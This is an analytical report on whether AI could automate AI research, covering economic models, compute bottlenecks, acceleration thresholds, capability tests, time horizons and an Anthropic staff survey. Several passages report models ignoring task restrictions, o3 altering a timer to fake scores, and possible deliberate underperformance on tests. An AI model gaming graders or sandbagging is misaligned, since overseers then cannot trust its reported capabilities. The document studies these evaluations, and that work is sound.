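The number of copies matters only in the second situation. To match the gain from partial automation, the laboratory needs about 20 times the original junior labour at an elasticity of 1, or about five times with perfect substitutes.

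Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, criticises the standard model of research for adding up all labour as if it were of one kind. This assumption of perfect substitution is hard to believe because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

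Tadepalli uses an elasticity of 0.61 (range 0 to 0.83). At 0.61, automating the junior role in the example gives 1.37, and the whole range lies below the break-even point of 0.85. This weakly favours partial automation. The elasticities are for substitution between research tasks rather than between junior and senior staff, and come largely from models of the wider economy.

The example also assumes that the displaced juniors contribute nothing further. If they made up a fifth of the staff and could all do senior work immediately, senior work would rise by 25%. Output at an elasticity of 0.5 would then be 1.55 instead of 1.24, and the break-even elasticity would fall to about 0.67. This overstates the gain from automating the single role, since people hired as juniors usually need years to become good senior researchers. Still, the ranking depends partly on what a laboratory does with the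 people whose jobs it automates.

### The case for partial automation

The argument for breadth starts from the O-ring model, which the economist Michael Kremer proposed in 1993 and named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The model multiplies the qualities of all the steps in making a product, so failure at any step ruins the product. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the example of a programmer whose code only partially works.

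Suppose an experiment has ten steps and people get each one right 90% of the time. The whole experiment succeeds 35% of the time. If AI makes five of the steps perfect, success rises to 59%. The five human steps also become more important. Improving one of them from 90% to 95% now adds 3.3 percentage points to the success rate, up from 1.9 before. The economist David Autor, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), makes the same point about automation in general, that making some steps cheaper or more reliable raises the value of the human steps that remain.

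Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker spends longer on the others and does them better. A senior researcher who no longer writes code, for example, might think harder about which experiment is worth running. Amdahl's law doesn't capture this benefit because it measures only how quickly people finish their tasks, not how well they do them.

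Gans and Goldfarb also argue that averaging AI's ability across tasks is misleading when the tasks depend on each other, because the effect of automation depends on where the bottlenecks are. AI that did 80% of a researcher's tasks might speed up research less than AI that did 40%, if only the second removed the bottleneck. They also find that firms may have to automate several tasks together to make automation worthwhile, even if AI improves smoothly. A laboratory could therefore make little use of AI in a role for some time and then automate much of it at once, which would make partial automation less useful as an early warning.

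Economists call the steps that hold back the rest weak links. Tadepalli applies this idea to AI research by dividing it into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, research output can never exceed:

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here L is what the staff would produce without AI, and σ is the elasticity between tasks. With α = 0.5 and an elasticity of zero, the ceiling is twice the original output, the same limit that Amdahl's law gives. At an elasticity of 0.61, it is 5.9 times the original output, because plentiful AI work partly makes up for scarce human work. The ceiling also rises quickly as AI takes on more tasks. At the same elasticity of 0.61, a fully automated junior role that accounted for 20% of tasks would have a ceiling of 1.8 times the original output, however many copies the laboratory ran. For 90% of tasks, the ceiling would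 be about 370 times. These figures are limits for unlimited AI labour, not forecasts.

METR applies similar reasoning to safety thresholds. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risks from automated R&D were low for the time being because Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the activities needed for R&D. METR agreed that the model posed very little risk of this kind, but was uncertain whether its inability to fully automate those activities was enough to show that.

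Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of the speed-up in METR's example, in which people only choose the direction of research. If that choice makes up 10% of the work and AI does everything else 50 times faster, a 100-hour project would take 10 + 1.8 = 11.8 hours. Research would run 8.5 times as fast, even though AI had not automated the whole process. The result is sensitive to the human share. If people needed another 5 hours per project to understand what the AI had done, the speed-up would fall to 6. A developer that looked only for full automation would miss a large speed-up in either case.

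### The case for a single role

The best argument for worrying about one fully automated role is that a laboratory can copy the AI that fills it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) expresses the number of copies as A × K / c, where A is the quality of the algorithms, K is the computing power available for running models, and c is the amount one copy needs at the start. If a laboratory has enough chips for 1,000 copies and its algorithms become three times as efficient, it can run 3,000 copies on the same chips without recruiting or training anyone.

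Chan and colleagues note that the copies could also work around the clock and much faster than people. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforces of leading laboratories will grow from thousands to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands.

Partial automation doesn't scale like this. In the example, work that used to take 100 hours still takes 50 hours of human time on the tasks that AI hasn't sped up. If the laboratory doubled its AI assistants without hiring anyone, most of them would be idle until people gave them work. Making the assistants faster could at most double the overall speed of the work. Growth beyond that would require more staff or AI that could do more of the tasks.

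Automating a whole job can also remove hand-offs. *Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps, in which AI can carry out neighbouring steps as a "chain". In a job with six steps, if AI does steps 1, 3 and 5, a person has to take over after each one. If it does steps 1, 2 and 3, there is only one hand-off. AI does half of the steps in both cases, but the chain needs less human attention. In the model, improvements in AI quality therefore produce disproportionately large gains. The same may happen when AI becomes able to do the last tasks in a role.

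The argument from copying is strong only if the copies' work is useful in large quantities. At an elasticity of 0.5, Hyperdimensional's hundreds of thousands of workers would raise output by at most 25% if they could do only junior work. The argument is much stronger if they could also do some senior work, or could make up for poorer judgement by trying more ideas. But trying more ideas usually means running more experiments, which also need chips.

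### Computing power as a limit

AI research uses computing power to train the final model, to run experiments, and for inference, which means running existing models. A laboratory that automates a role needs computing power to run copies of the AI model that does the job. If its supply of chips is fixed, running these copies leaves fewer chips for the experiments they are supposed to carry out.

A shortage of experiments would reduce the gains in this example. Suppose output depends equally on research labour and experimental computing, with an elasticity of 0.5 between them, and the number of experiments the laboratory can run stays the same. The 10.8-fold increase in labour from perfectly substitutable juniors then multiplies output by only 1.83, the 1.82-fold increase from partial automation by 1.29, and the 1.24-fold increase from automating juniors at a low elasticity by 1.11. Under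 these assumptions, no increase in labour could double output.

A chip shortage doesn't change the ranking, because it limits both kinds of labour. In practice, though, it might favour partial automation, because choosing experiments well matters more when chips are scarce, and senior researchers presumably do most of the choosing. A system that helped them choose better could save more computing power than thousands of copies of an automated junior researcher that ran experiments faster.

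Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power in AI research. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how the companies responded as computing became cheaper relative to wages. If a company buys much more computing per employee when computing becomes relatively cheaper, labour and computing are probably good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which suggests that a shortage of chips need not hold back automated research.

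They then accounted for the need to run larger experiments when the leading models are larger. Although each calculation became cheaper, an experiment near the scale of the best model became more expensive. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On this estimate, adding researchers without adding large-scale experiments would contribute nothing.

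The difference affects whether automated research could set off an intelligence explosion, in which algorithms improve explosively on a fixed supply of chips. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI can already replace human researchers perfectly. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion is possible as long as new ideas do not become harder to find too quickly. If it is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as the field advances, in which case human researchers could have caused one by themselves. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible. Automating every research job might therefore produce a burst of progress that fades.

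Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Each is based on 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu report that their checks gave qualitatively similar results, but in one check, changing how they calculated the price of computing lowered the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1, the value that separates the two conclusions.

The data on experiments are especially weak. Whitfill and Wu had one reported ratio, for OpenAI in 2024, and assumed that every company always used one third as much computing for research as for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024 and final training runs 10%. The two figures may be based on different definitions of research. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the estimated elasticity,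 but if the ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be badly wrong.

### When acceleration sustains itself

A one-off gain of 1.82 would make research faster but would not keep accelerating it. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would speed up further without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. They follow a loop in which better algorithms produce more capable models, which add to research effort, which in turn improves the algorithms. They measure the strength of each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

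- The return to research compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. Both seem to have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set this number at 1.
- The response of capabilities to algorithms is about 6.5. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results, and a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to it.
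- The response of research effort to capabilities is how much more research the laboratory gets done when its models improve by one point. Cunningham and colleagues had almost no evidence for it.

They therefore calculated that the missing number must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to raise research effort by roughly 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

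For a rough comparison, Cunningham and colleagues used a staff survey in which Anthropic engineers reported being four times as productive with Claude. They assumed the benefit was negligible in February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. The index had risen 16 points since then, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point. At that rate, the product of the three numbers would be a little under 0.6. For the product to reach 1, the engineers' gain would have had to be about tenfold.

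The true average was probably below 9% per point, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate and it measures the productivity of people, who are only one input to research. But the rate may have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, it would have been 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say the response is probably growing, so their estimate is better evidence about the past year and a half than about the latest models.

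None of the three numbers refers to anyone's job, so AI could strengthen the loop by replacing junior staff, helping everybody a little, or doing something no employee does. Full automation would not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration. The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably cause an intelligence explosion, but Cunningham and colleagues reply that an explosion might not follow if ideas become harder to find or if something else, such as data or experiments, runs short.

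AI that is good at only some research may cause a "growth spurt". Suppose a model's efficiency depends on two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI makes one of them 10 times more efficient. By the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law, overall efficiency rises to 1.82 times its original level, and further progress on that process alone can never raise it above 2 times. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) similarly compares AI to a robot that picks only the low-hanging fruit. A laboratory's research could accelerate rapidly after part of it is automated and then slow down, unless AI learned to improve the remaining parts in time.

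In Tadepalli's model, acceleration sustains itself only if two conditions are met, and exceeding one does not make up for missing the other. AI has to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, or people will hold back progress. AI also has to become cheaper to run quickly enough, or the laboratory will spread a fixed amount of AI labour over more and more tasks. A laboratory that has automated one junior role will therefore eventually stop benefiting from extra copies unless AI learns other people's tasks. A laboratory with AI in every role will eventually need more AI labour to keep accelerating.

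Tadepalli estimates both rates from past trends, on a scale where acceleration requires each to exceed 1. The estimates are 3.45 for the spread to new tasks (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for the fall in running costs (range 0.45 to 2.52). Both rates exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges are rough and the model leaves out experimental computing.

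This seems more worrying than the result from Cunningham and colleagues, but they ask whether the loop is already strong enough, while Tadepalli asks whether past trends would eventually make it so. In Tadepalli's model, acceleration also happens even though some research tasks are always left to humans. If this is right, full automation is not necessary for self-sustaining acceleration either.

In the estimate for new tasks, Tadepalli measures how much of research AI can do by assuming that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. This is false because AI capabilities are uneven. A model may complete a two-day programming task and fail at a ten-minute decision about whether a result makes sense. This matters for role-based thresholds because, if such decisions are the bottleneck, longer time horizons could greatly overstate how quickly AI is replacing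 human researchers.

### Quantities nobody has measured well

The most important number in the example is the elasticity between junior and senior research work, and nobody has measured it well. Cunningham and colleagues treat all research staff as one input, and ask laboratories for headcounts by seniority so that economists can separate junior from senior staff. Until someone does that, nobody can say with confidence whether replacing juniors or helping everybody would speed up research more.

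Other quantities decide whether a speed-up could sustain itself. In a research note on the paper, published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors say the most uncertain link is how much improvements in model capability increase the rate of algorithmic progress. They call their calibration "very loose" and cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration. Tadepalli finds that published estimates of how quickly AI becomes more efficient differ by a factor of ten. In that model, learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether acceleration sustains itself, while learning all the other inputs would remove 24%.

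There are also no public figures for the share of research budgets that laboratories spend on running AI systems as researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Without the starting level, readers cannot tell whether the share grew, for example, from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. METR recommends that Anthropic report its spending on the inputs to AI research and its algorithmic efficiency over time, because these can reveal acceleration earlier than a staff survey can. Both measures would help show whether a pace-based threshold was near, even if no job had disappeared.

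Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could randomly give teams different amounts of labour and computing power, although this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Laboratories could ask the same question about junior and senior staff, but the answers might reveal little about how well one can substitute for the other. In the example, doubling junior labour raises output by 11% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, 15% if it is 1, and 20% if the two are perfect substitutes, and few managers could tell these increases apart. The differences become large only when junior labour grows many times over, which no manager has experienced.

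## Task tests and what they show about a whole job

Nobody knows how much a laboratory would gain from automating a particular job, but developers can test whether a model can do the job. They usually use tasks that are easier than the job itself. A model that fails these tasks cannot do the job, so the developer can conclude that it has not reached the threshold.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 applies this reasoning to a set of small research tasks. A model that could not do most of them would not meet expectations as an entry-level researcher. Anthropic therefore treated failure as strong evidence that a model was below the AI R&D-4 threshold, but a high score only as a reason to look more closely.

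This reasoning suits a threshold that requires AI to do all of a job, because a model that cannot do one essential task has not met it. It suits OpenAI's High threshold much less well, because a model can reach that level through partial automation.

A failed test doesn't show that a model lacks an ability if the model failed because its scaffolding was poor, safety filters blocked its answers, or it was deliberately underperforming. In one test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the model's best speedup of a program was 190-fold with the standard scaffolding and 427-fold with an experimental version. If Anthropic had required a 300-fold speedup, the model would have failed with the standard scaffolding and passed with the experimental version.

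### Anthropic's checkpoint and research tasks

Anthropic set a checkpoint below its AI R&D-4 threshold. A model reached the checkpoint when it could do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person 2 to 8 hours. Reaching it was a signal to have stronger security in place and to start testing for AI R&D-4.

Anthropic tested its models on 45 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of real bugs in Python projects. The model gets the bug report and the code, and automatic tests check its repair. Anthropic chose problems that would take a person more than an hour, and set the pass mark at half of them, averaged over ten trials. Opus 4.5 solved 21 and Opus 4.6 solved 21.24, both just short of the 22.5 required.

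These problems don't represent "a wide range" of tasks well, because they are all bug repairs in one programming language and some may take less than two hours. The lack of progress is also odd, because Opus 4.6 was better than Opus 4.5 at almost everything else. Some of the unsolved problems may have been faulty rather than hard.

Anthropic built two test suites for AI R&D-4. The first has six kinds of task, and experts wrote reference solutions for most of them. The table gives the best results for one version of each kind.

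| Task | Reference result and estimated human time | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a low-level program for a chip | 200 times faster, 8 hours; 300 times, 40 hours | 252 times | 190 times; 427 with experimental scaffolding |
| Speed up the training code of a small language model | 4 times faster, 4–8 hours | 16.5 times | 34 times |
| Build scaffolding that improves a weaker model | Score of 0.9, 8 hours | 0.975 | 0.975 |
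| Train a four-legged robot to move | Score of 12, 4 hours | 19.5 | 21.0 |
| Forecast a time series (hard version) | Error of 5.3, no time given | 5.71 | 5.86 |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar language | 90% of complex tests, 40 hours | 69.4% | 65.8% |

Opus 4.6 and its predecessor both passed four of the six tasks. Opus 4.6 did slightly worse on the other two, forecasting and the compiler. Failing a task shows that a model can't do a job only if the job requires that task. Few junior researchers ever need to write a compiler, so failing that task is weak evidence that Opus 4.6 falls short of AI R&D-4.

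The second suite is closer to a researcher's job. Its tasks come from training materials for alignment research and from smaller versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers had worked on. Anthropic combined the scores into a weighted average and set a deliberately low cut-off of 0.6, below which it could be confident that a model had not reached AI R&D-4. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.612. Anthropic acknowledged that the cut-off was subjective, so Opus 4.5 passing it by 0.004 is weak evidence of what the model can do, but Anthropic could no longer use the suite to rule out that either model had reached the threshold.

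### The training-code task

When tested on speeding up training code, Anthropic's models made it about 3 times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need 4 to 8 hours to make the same code 4 times faster.

Speed-ups don't grow in proportion to effort, so the comparison does not mean that the model did 13 times as much work as the person. For the chip program, Anthropic estimates that a person would need about an hour to reach 4 times the original speed, 8 hours to reach 200 times, and 40 hours to reach 300 times. Without similar estimates for the training code, nobody can convert the 52-times speed-up into human hours.

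A laboratory's research would not become 52 times faster either. The task uses a small model and code with a lot of room for improvement, whereas engineers have already spent years improving the code for large training runs. Still, the results are good evidence that AI has overtaken skilled people at a task with a clear measure of success, where it can see at once whether a change makes the code faster.

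### After a model passes

By February 2026 Anthropic considered most of its automated AI R&D tests saturated, meaning that models scored too highly for the results to help rule out AI R&D-4. It said it was discontinuing the first suite. Anthropic could no longer cite failure on these tests as evidence that a model couldn't do the whole job, and success on them was not equally good evidence that it could.

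A model can pass a fair sample of tasks and still be unable to do the whole job. Suppose a developer draws 20 tasks at random from everything a junior researcher does, and a model passes all of them. At the usual 95% confidence level, the model could still fail at up to 14% of the job. Failing at that much would keep it below a threshold that requires full automation.

Developers choose test tasks that are short, self-contained and easy to grade, so test suites are not random samples of the job. AI is likely to do best on tasks of this kind. Anthropic acknowledged in November 2025 that its tests covered short pieces of a junior researcher's daily work rather than the long, complex work that the full role requires.

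The scoring also favours the model. Anthropic ran each test 30 times and in most cases reported the best result. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would have a 96% chance of passing at least once in 30 attempts. Reporting the best result makes sense when a developer is trying to rule out a capability and wants to avoid underestimating the model. But it is poor evidence that a model can do a job, because an employer needs to know how the model will usually perform.

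Models also get some high scores by breaking a task's rules, and an employee who did that would not have completed the assignment. Anthropic found that recent models often ignored restrictions in two versions of the chip-program task, and that its automatic grader did not detect the violations. Anthropic's scaffolding contributed by repeatedly prompting the model to look for further improvements.

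Anthropic also had direct evidence that its tests missed part of the job. Its own developers' use of Opus 4.6 included a significant number of real research tasks that the model failed to complete but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. In principle, Anthropic could turn those failures into new tests and rule out the threshold again. It said it might build longer tasks but might also have to rely more on expert judgement. Longer tests are expensive because someone has to design them and a skilled person has to spend days or weeks on each one to provide a comparison.

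### OpenAI's self-improvement tests

OpenAI's tests show how much a model's results can depend on the kind of task. In April 2025, OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reported five tests for AI self-improvement. The scores are now far out of date, but they come from the same models at the same time:

- In questions from OpenAI's own interviews for research engineers, o3 and o4-mini had near-perfect scores on 18 coding problems. OpenAI considered this test saturated.
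- On 477 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a version of o3 solved 71%.
- OpenAI asked the models to reproduce code changes that its employees had made. The best result was 44%, by o3.
- SWE-Lancer consists of freelance software jobs for which clients had paid a total of $453,800. The version of o3 that OpenAI planned to release earned $86,100, or 19%.
- PaperBench asks a model to replicate 20 AI research papers from scratch, with 8,316 separately graded steps. The best score was 24%, by o4-mini, and o3 scored 18%.

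Doing well in an hour-long coding interview doesn't show that an AI model has the other skills the job needs, although people who do well usually have them. The model that scored almost perfectly on OpenAI's interview questions could reproduce fewer than half of its engineers' code changes. OpenAI drew the same conclusion, noting that its interview questions take about an hour while real research projects take from a month to more than a year.

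A test of whether a model can reproduce an employee's code change is closer to the job, but it leaves out much of what the employee did. Someone at OpenAI described the required change for the model, and hidden tests checked the result. The employee may have had to notice the problem, decide it was worth solving and choose between several solutions. A model could score 100% on this test without being able to do any of those things.

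o3 and o4-mini did poorly on the more realistic tasks, so OpenAI concluded that they lacked the abilities required for the High threshold. That was probably right for models this weak. But this inference will become less reliable as scores rise, because High depends on how much a model helps researchers, and none of these tests measured that.

### RE-Bench and Amazon's Nova models

METR's RE-Bench compares AI agents with human experts on seven machine-learning engineering problems under time limits. An agent gets a computing budget, some unfinished code and a goal, and has to run experiments to improve its result. The problems are more open-ended than fixing bugs because there are many ways to make progress, but the agent is still told exactly what to improve.

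Amazon has used RE-Bench to check its models against its very high threshold for automated AI R&D. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes three of the problems. In one, Nova Premier had to repair a deliberately damaged part of a language model. It found the damaged part and worked out much of the language model's structure from error messages, but submitted a model that crashed when the grader tried to run it.

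METR reviewed Nova Premier's work on six problems and found that every solution either did not work or was materially worse than the reference solution. It concluded that the model could not yet drive fully automated research. METR also reviewed some simulated research scenarios and recommended repeating some of them without Amazon's safety filters, in case the filters had hidden what the model could do.

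Amazon used RE-Bench again for a smaller model, as Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*. On the repair problem, Nova 2.0 Lite copied parts from a working model without checking that they were the right size. In another problem, it had to design and train a language model using only a few permitted operations. It tried a series of designs but overlooked the training. METR judged that this model, too, was below Amazon's threshold.

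These results are good examples of a convincing rule-out, because a system that forgets to train its model cannot replace the whole research staff of an AI company. But Amazon described Nova 2.0 Lite's RE-Bench results in words rather than scores, so outsiders cannot tell how quickly its models are improving. The results are also weak evidence about stronger models from other companies.

A high score on RE-Bench would also need to be checked for tampering. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 on speeding up a chip program, the model successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts. For example, it altered the timer so that the program appeared to run implausibly fast. METR scored such attempts as zero when it calculated the model's time horizon.

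### Time horizons

METR estimates a model's time horizon by giving it tasks of different lengths and fitting a curve to show how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person, so the horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works, which may be only a few minutes.

The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, and it is a better guide to what someone could delegate without checking everything. But a system still fails about one in five tasks of that length, and few employers would keep a researcher with that failure rate.

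According to OpenAI's summary of METR's results, o3 had a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half in 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours and 20 minutes, although a correction in March reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

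METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, presumably because too few of the tasks are that long. Developers therefore cannot use these tasks to reliably distinguish a model with a 20-hour horizon from one with a 60-hour horizon. This is also a problem for the proposal to replace OpenAI's Critical level with a two-month limit. At 160 working hours a month, a developer would need to measure horizons of 320 hours, 20 times as long as METR can now measure reliably.

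### From 16 hours to several months

A horizon of 16 hours, or two working days, may not be enough for a junior researcher's job. Much of that job consists of tasks that take a day or two, but a project combines many such tasks, and an error in one can ruin the rest.

Suppose a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work. Its chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours is then 0.5^(t/16). It would complete 80% of five-hour tasks, 18% of tasks that take a 40-hour week, and about one in a thousand tasks that take a 160-hour month.

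This calculation is too pessimistic if the model can recover from its mistakes. Human researchers also make mistakes every week, but they usually notice that something is wrong and go back to fix it. A model that did this well could complete much longer projects than the formula predicts, but if it didn't notice its mistakes, it might do even worse than the formula predicts, because it would build further work on a false result.

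A junior researcher's manager also checks their work, so the relevant task length may be the time between checks rather than how long the researcher has had the job. If the manager checks once a week, the model needs to succeed at 40-hour tasks. On the same assumption, an 80% success rate at that length would require a 50% horizon of about 124 hours. If the manager checks once a month, the required 50% horizon would be about 500 hours.

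Models could handle tasks this long fairly soon. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. At that rate, a model with a 16-hour horizon would be about a year away from handling the 40-hour tasks and 21 months away from the 160-hour ones. The current gap between a two-day task and a whole job is therefore weak evidence that the job will be safe from automation for long.

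A stronger reason for doubt is that the longer tasks in a job are often also less well specified. A test has to specify what counts as success so that it can be graded. A junior researcher might instead be told that the new training data seem to be making the model worse at coding, and be asked to look into it. They would have to decide what "worse" means, which explanations are worth testing and when they have enough evidence to stop. A model's horizon on well-specified tasks may be much longer than on tasks like this.

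Feedback in real research also often comes late. In the training-code task, a model can make a change, measure the speed and try again hundreds of times. But a researcher's choice about data may seem harmless in a small experiment and cause trouble only when the laboratory trains a larger model two months later. The researcher cannot try hundreds of versions and has to judge which small experiments to trust.

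### Giving AI a real research question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the job itself. It uses the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for analysing tables no longer resemble the data it started with.

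The questions came from unpublished papers, so Claude Opus 4.8 could not look up the answers. It had six days to answer each question and write a paper. It had $3,000 for model usage, further credits for experiments, and full access to a computer and the web. The original authors then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission, on a scale from 1 to 6.

The agents did all the engineering without help, except that people had to fix a bug in the scaffolding. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues had asked their collaborators for predictions beforehand, and 9 of the 11 who answered on this point expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

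Both papers were nevertheless clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1. The reviewers found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ones. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, abandoned them too soon and presented the failures as findings. In the tabular data study, the agent tried a few methods and concluded that no method of that kind could work, which the reviewer called a "proof by example" fallacy.

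The agents also managed their projects badly. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. They had other AI systems review their drafts, which turned up many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of changing the research.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffolding, because better scaffolding might have helped. This agent used a more realistic dataset, but it spent its whole model budget in just over two days and again failed to make a new contribution, so the problem probably was not limited to one model or one set of tools.

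These results suggest that the engineering in AI research is now much easier to automate than the judgement. This difference would help explain how models can saturate Anthropic's tests and still fail at ordinary research. It also allows for a lot of partial automation. A researcher who chose the datasets and told the agent when to start again might have got a good paper from the same six days of engineering.

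The study is weaker evidence about the entry-level role. Many junior researchers would also fail to produce a paper good enough for NeurIPS alone in six days, and the original authors had spent months on theirs. Kirgis and colleagues did not give any junior researchers the same questions and deadline, so nobody knows whether the agents did worse than a new employee would have.

The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which could have influenced the design. The sample was also only two papers. The team could not test Anthropic's Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI R&D, but the team planned further experiments with newer models. The rejections are therefore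 evidence only about the models of mid-2026.

Anonymous peer review would avoid some of these biases, and AI-written papers have occasionally passed it. In 2025, one of three papers by a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop. But a developer can submit many papers and publicise only the successes. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers accepted by the first.

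### Newer tests of research

Several tests from late 2026 are designed to resemble real research more closely. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on computer science research and development. An agent passes only if its final submission beats the human reference on every measure, including on workloads held back for grading. This is much stricter than reporting the best of 30 attempts, and it makes it harder to pass by tuning a solution to the examples provided.

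*Into the Unknown* (2026) uses open scientific research problems, while *ARE-bench* (2026) is built from researchers' real working sessions and workspaces. Real sessions are promising because they can preserve the unclear requests and untidy files that test designers normally remove. But each session is only a small part of a job, so a model could do well in all of them and still lose track of a three-month project.

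To test the role directly, a developer would give a model and several new employees the same projects for those three months, with the same managers and permissions. No developer appears to have published such a trial. It would be expensive, and at the current pace of progress the developer would probably have a stronger model to evaluate before it had the results.

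## Asking laboratory staff whether AI could replace a junior colleague

Once its models had passed most of its research tests, Anthropic relied on the judgment of its own staff, who used the models every day on real projects. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that measuring a model's effect on its own research could be more efficient than building a fixed set of tasks, and ultimately more accurate. It already used expert opinion to assess other risks, for instance by asking biologists to test how much a model could help someone make a weapon.

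By February 2026, staff opinions had become the main evidence. Anthropic based its finding that Opus 4.6 was below the AI R&D-4 threshold primarily on a survey of 16 employees.

### Sixteen answers about Opus 4.6

Anthropic asked these employees whether three months of modest improvements to scaffolding and tools would turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an L4 researcher in their area. L4 is the company's grade for entry-level researchers and engineers and is unrelated to the 4 in AI R&D-4.

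Eleven of the 16 respondents chose the lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Of the other five (31%), three initially thought replacement was likely with the improvements, and two thought Opus 4.6 could already do it. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random, that result would be compatible with anything from 11% to 59% of its technical staff thinking replacement was likely or already possible.

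Anthropic then contacted those five people because some of their answers were inconsistent. For example, someone might say that the model could replace an L4 but also doubt that it could handle a week-long task even with human help. According to Anthropic, each of the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the final result as 0 out of 16.

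That figure was slightly wrong, because one of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. METR learned this when it reviewed the risk report in which Anthropic relied on the survey. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. In fact, fifteen respondents put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer.

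The five answers that changed or were dropped after follow-up conversations matter more than the one missing answer, which would hardly have changed the decision. Asking people what they meant is reasonable, but if nearly a third of the technical staff surveyed misread the question or quickly changed their minds, some of the eleven who answered "unlikely" may have misread it too. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk, so it could find only mistakes that overstated the risk.

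### METR's objections

METR's most serious criticism of the questionnaire was that its lowest option covered every probability from 0 to 50%. Someone who thought Opus 4.6 had a 2% chance of being able to replace an L4 would have ticked the same box as someone who put the chance at 45%. Fifteen answers of "under 50%" therefore can't show that a model is far enough below the threshold to rule out the capability.

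METR also doubted that staff can accurately judge how AI affects their work, and especially that they can predict what a model they have not used for long could do with better tools. This is a problem for any survey conducted before a release, when few people have used the new model for long.

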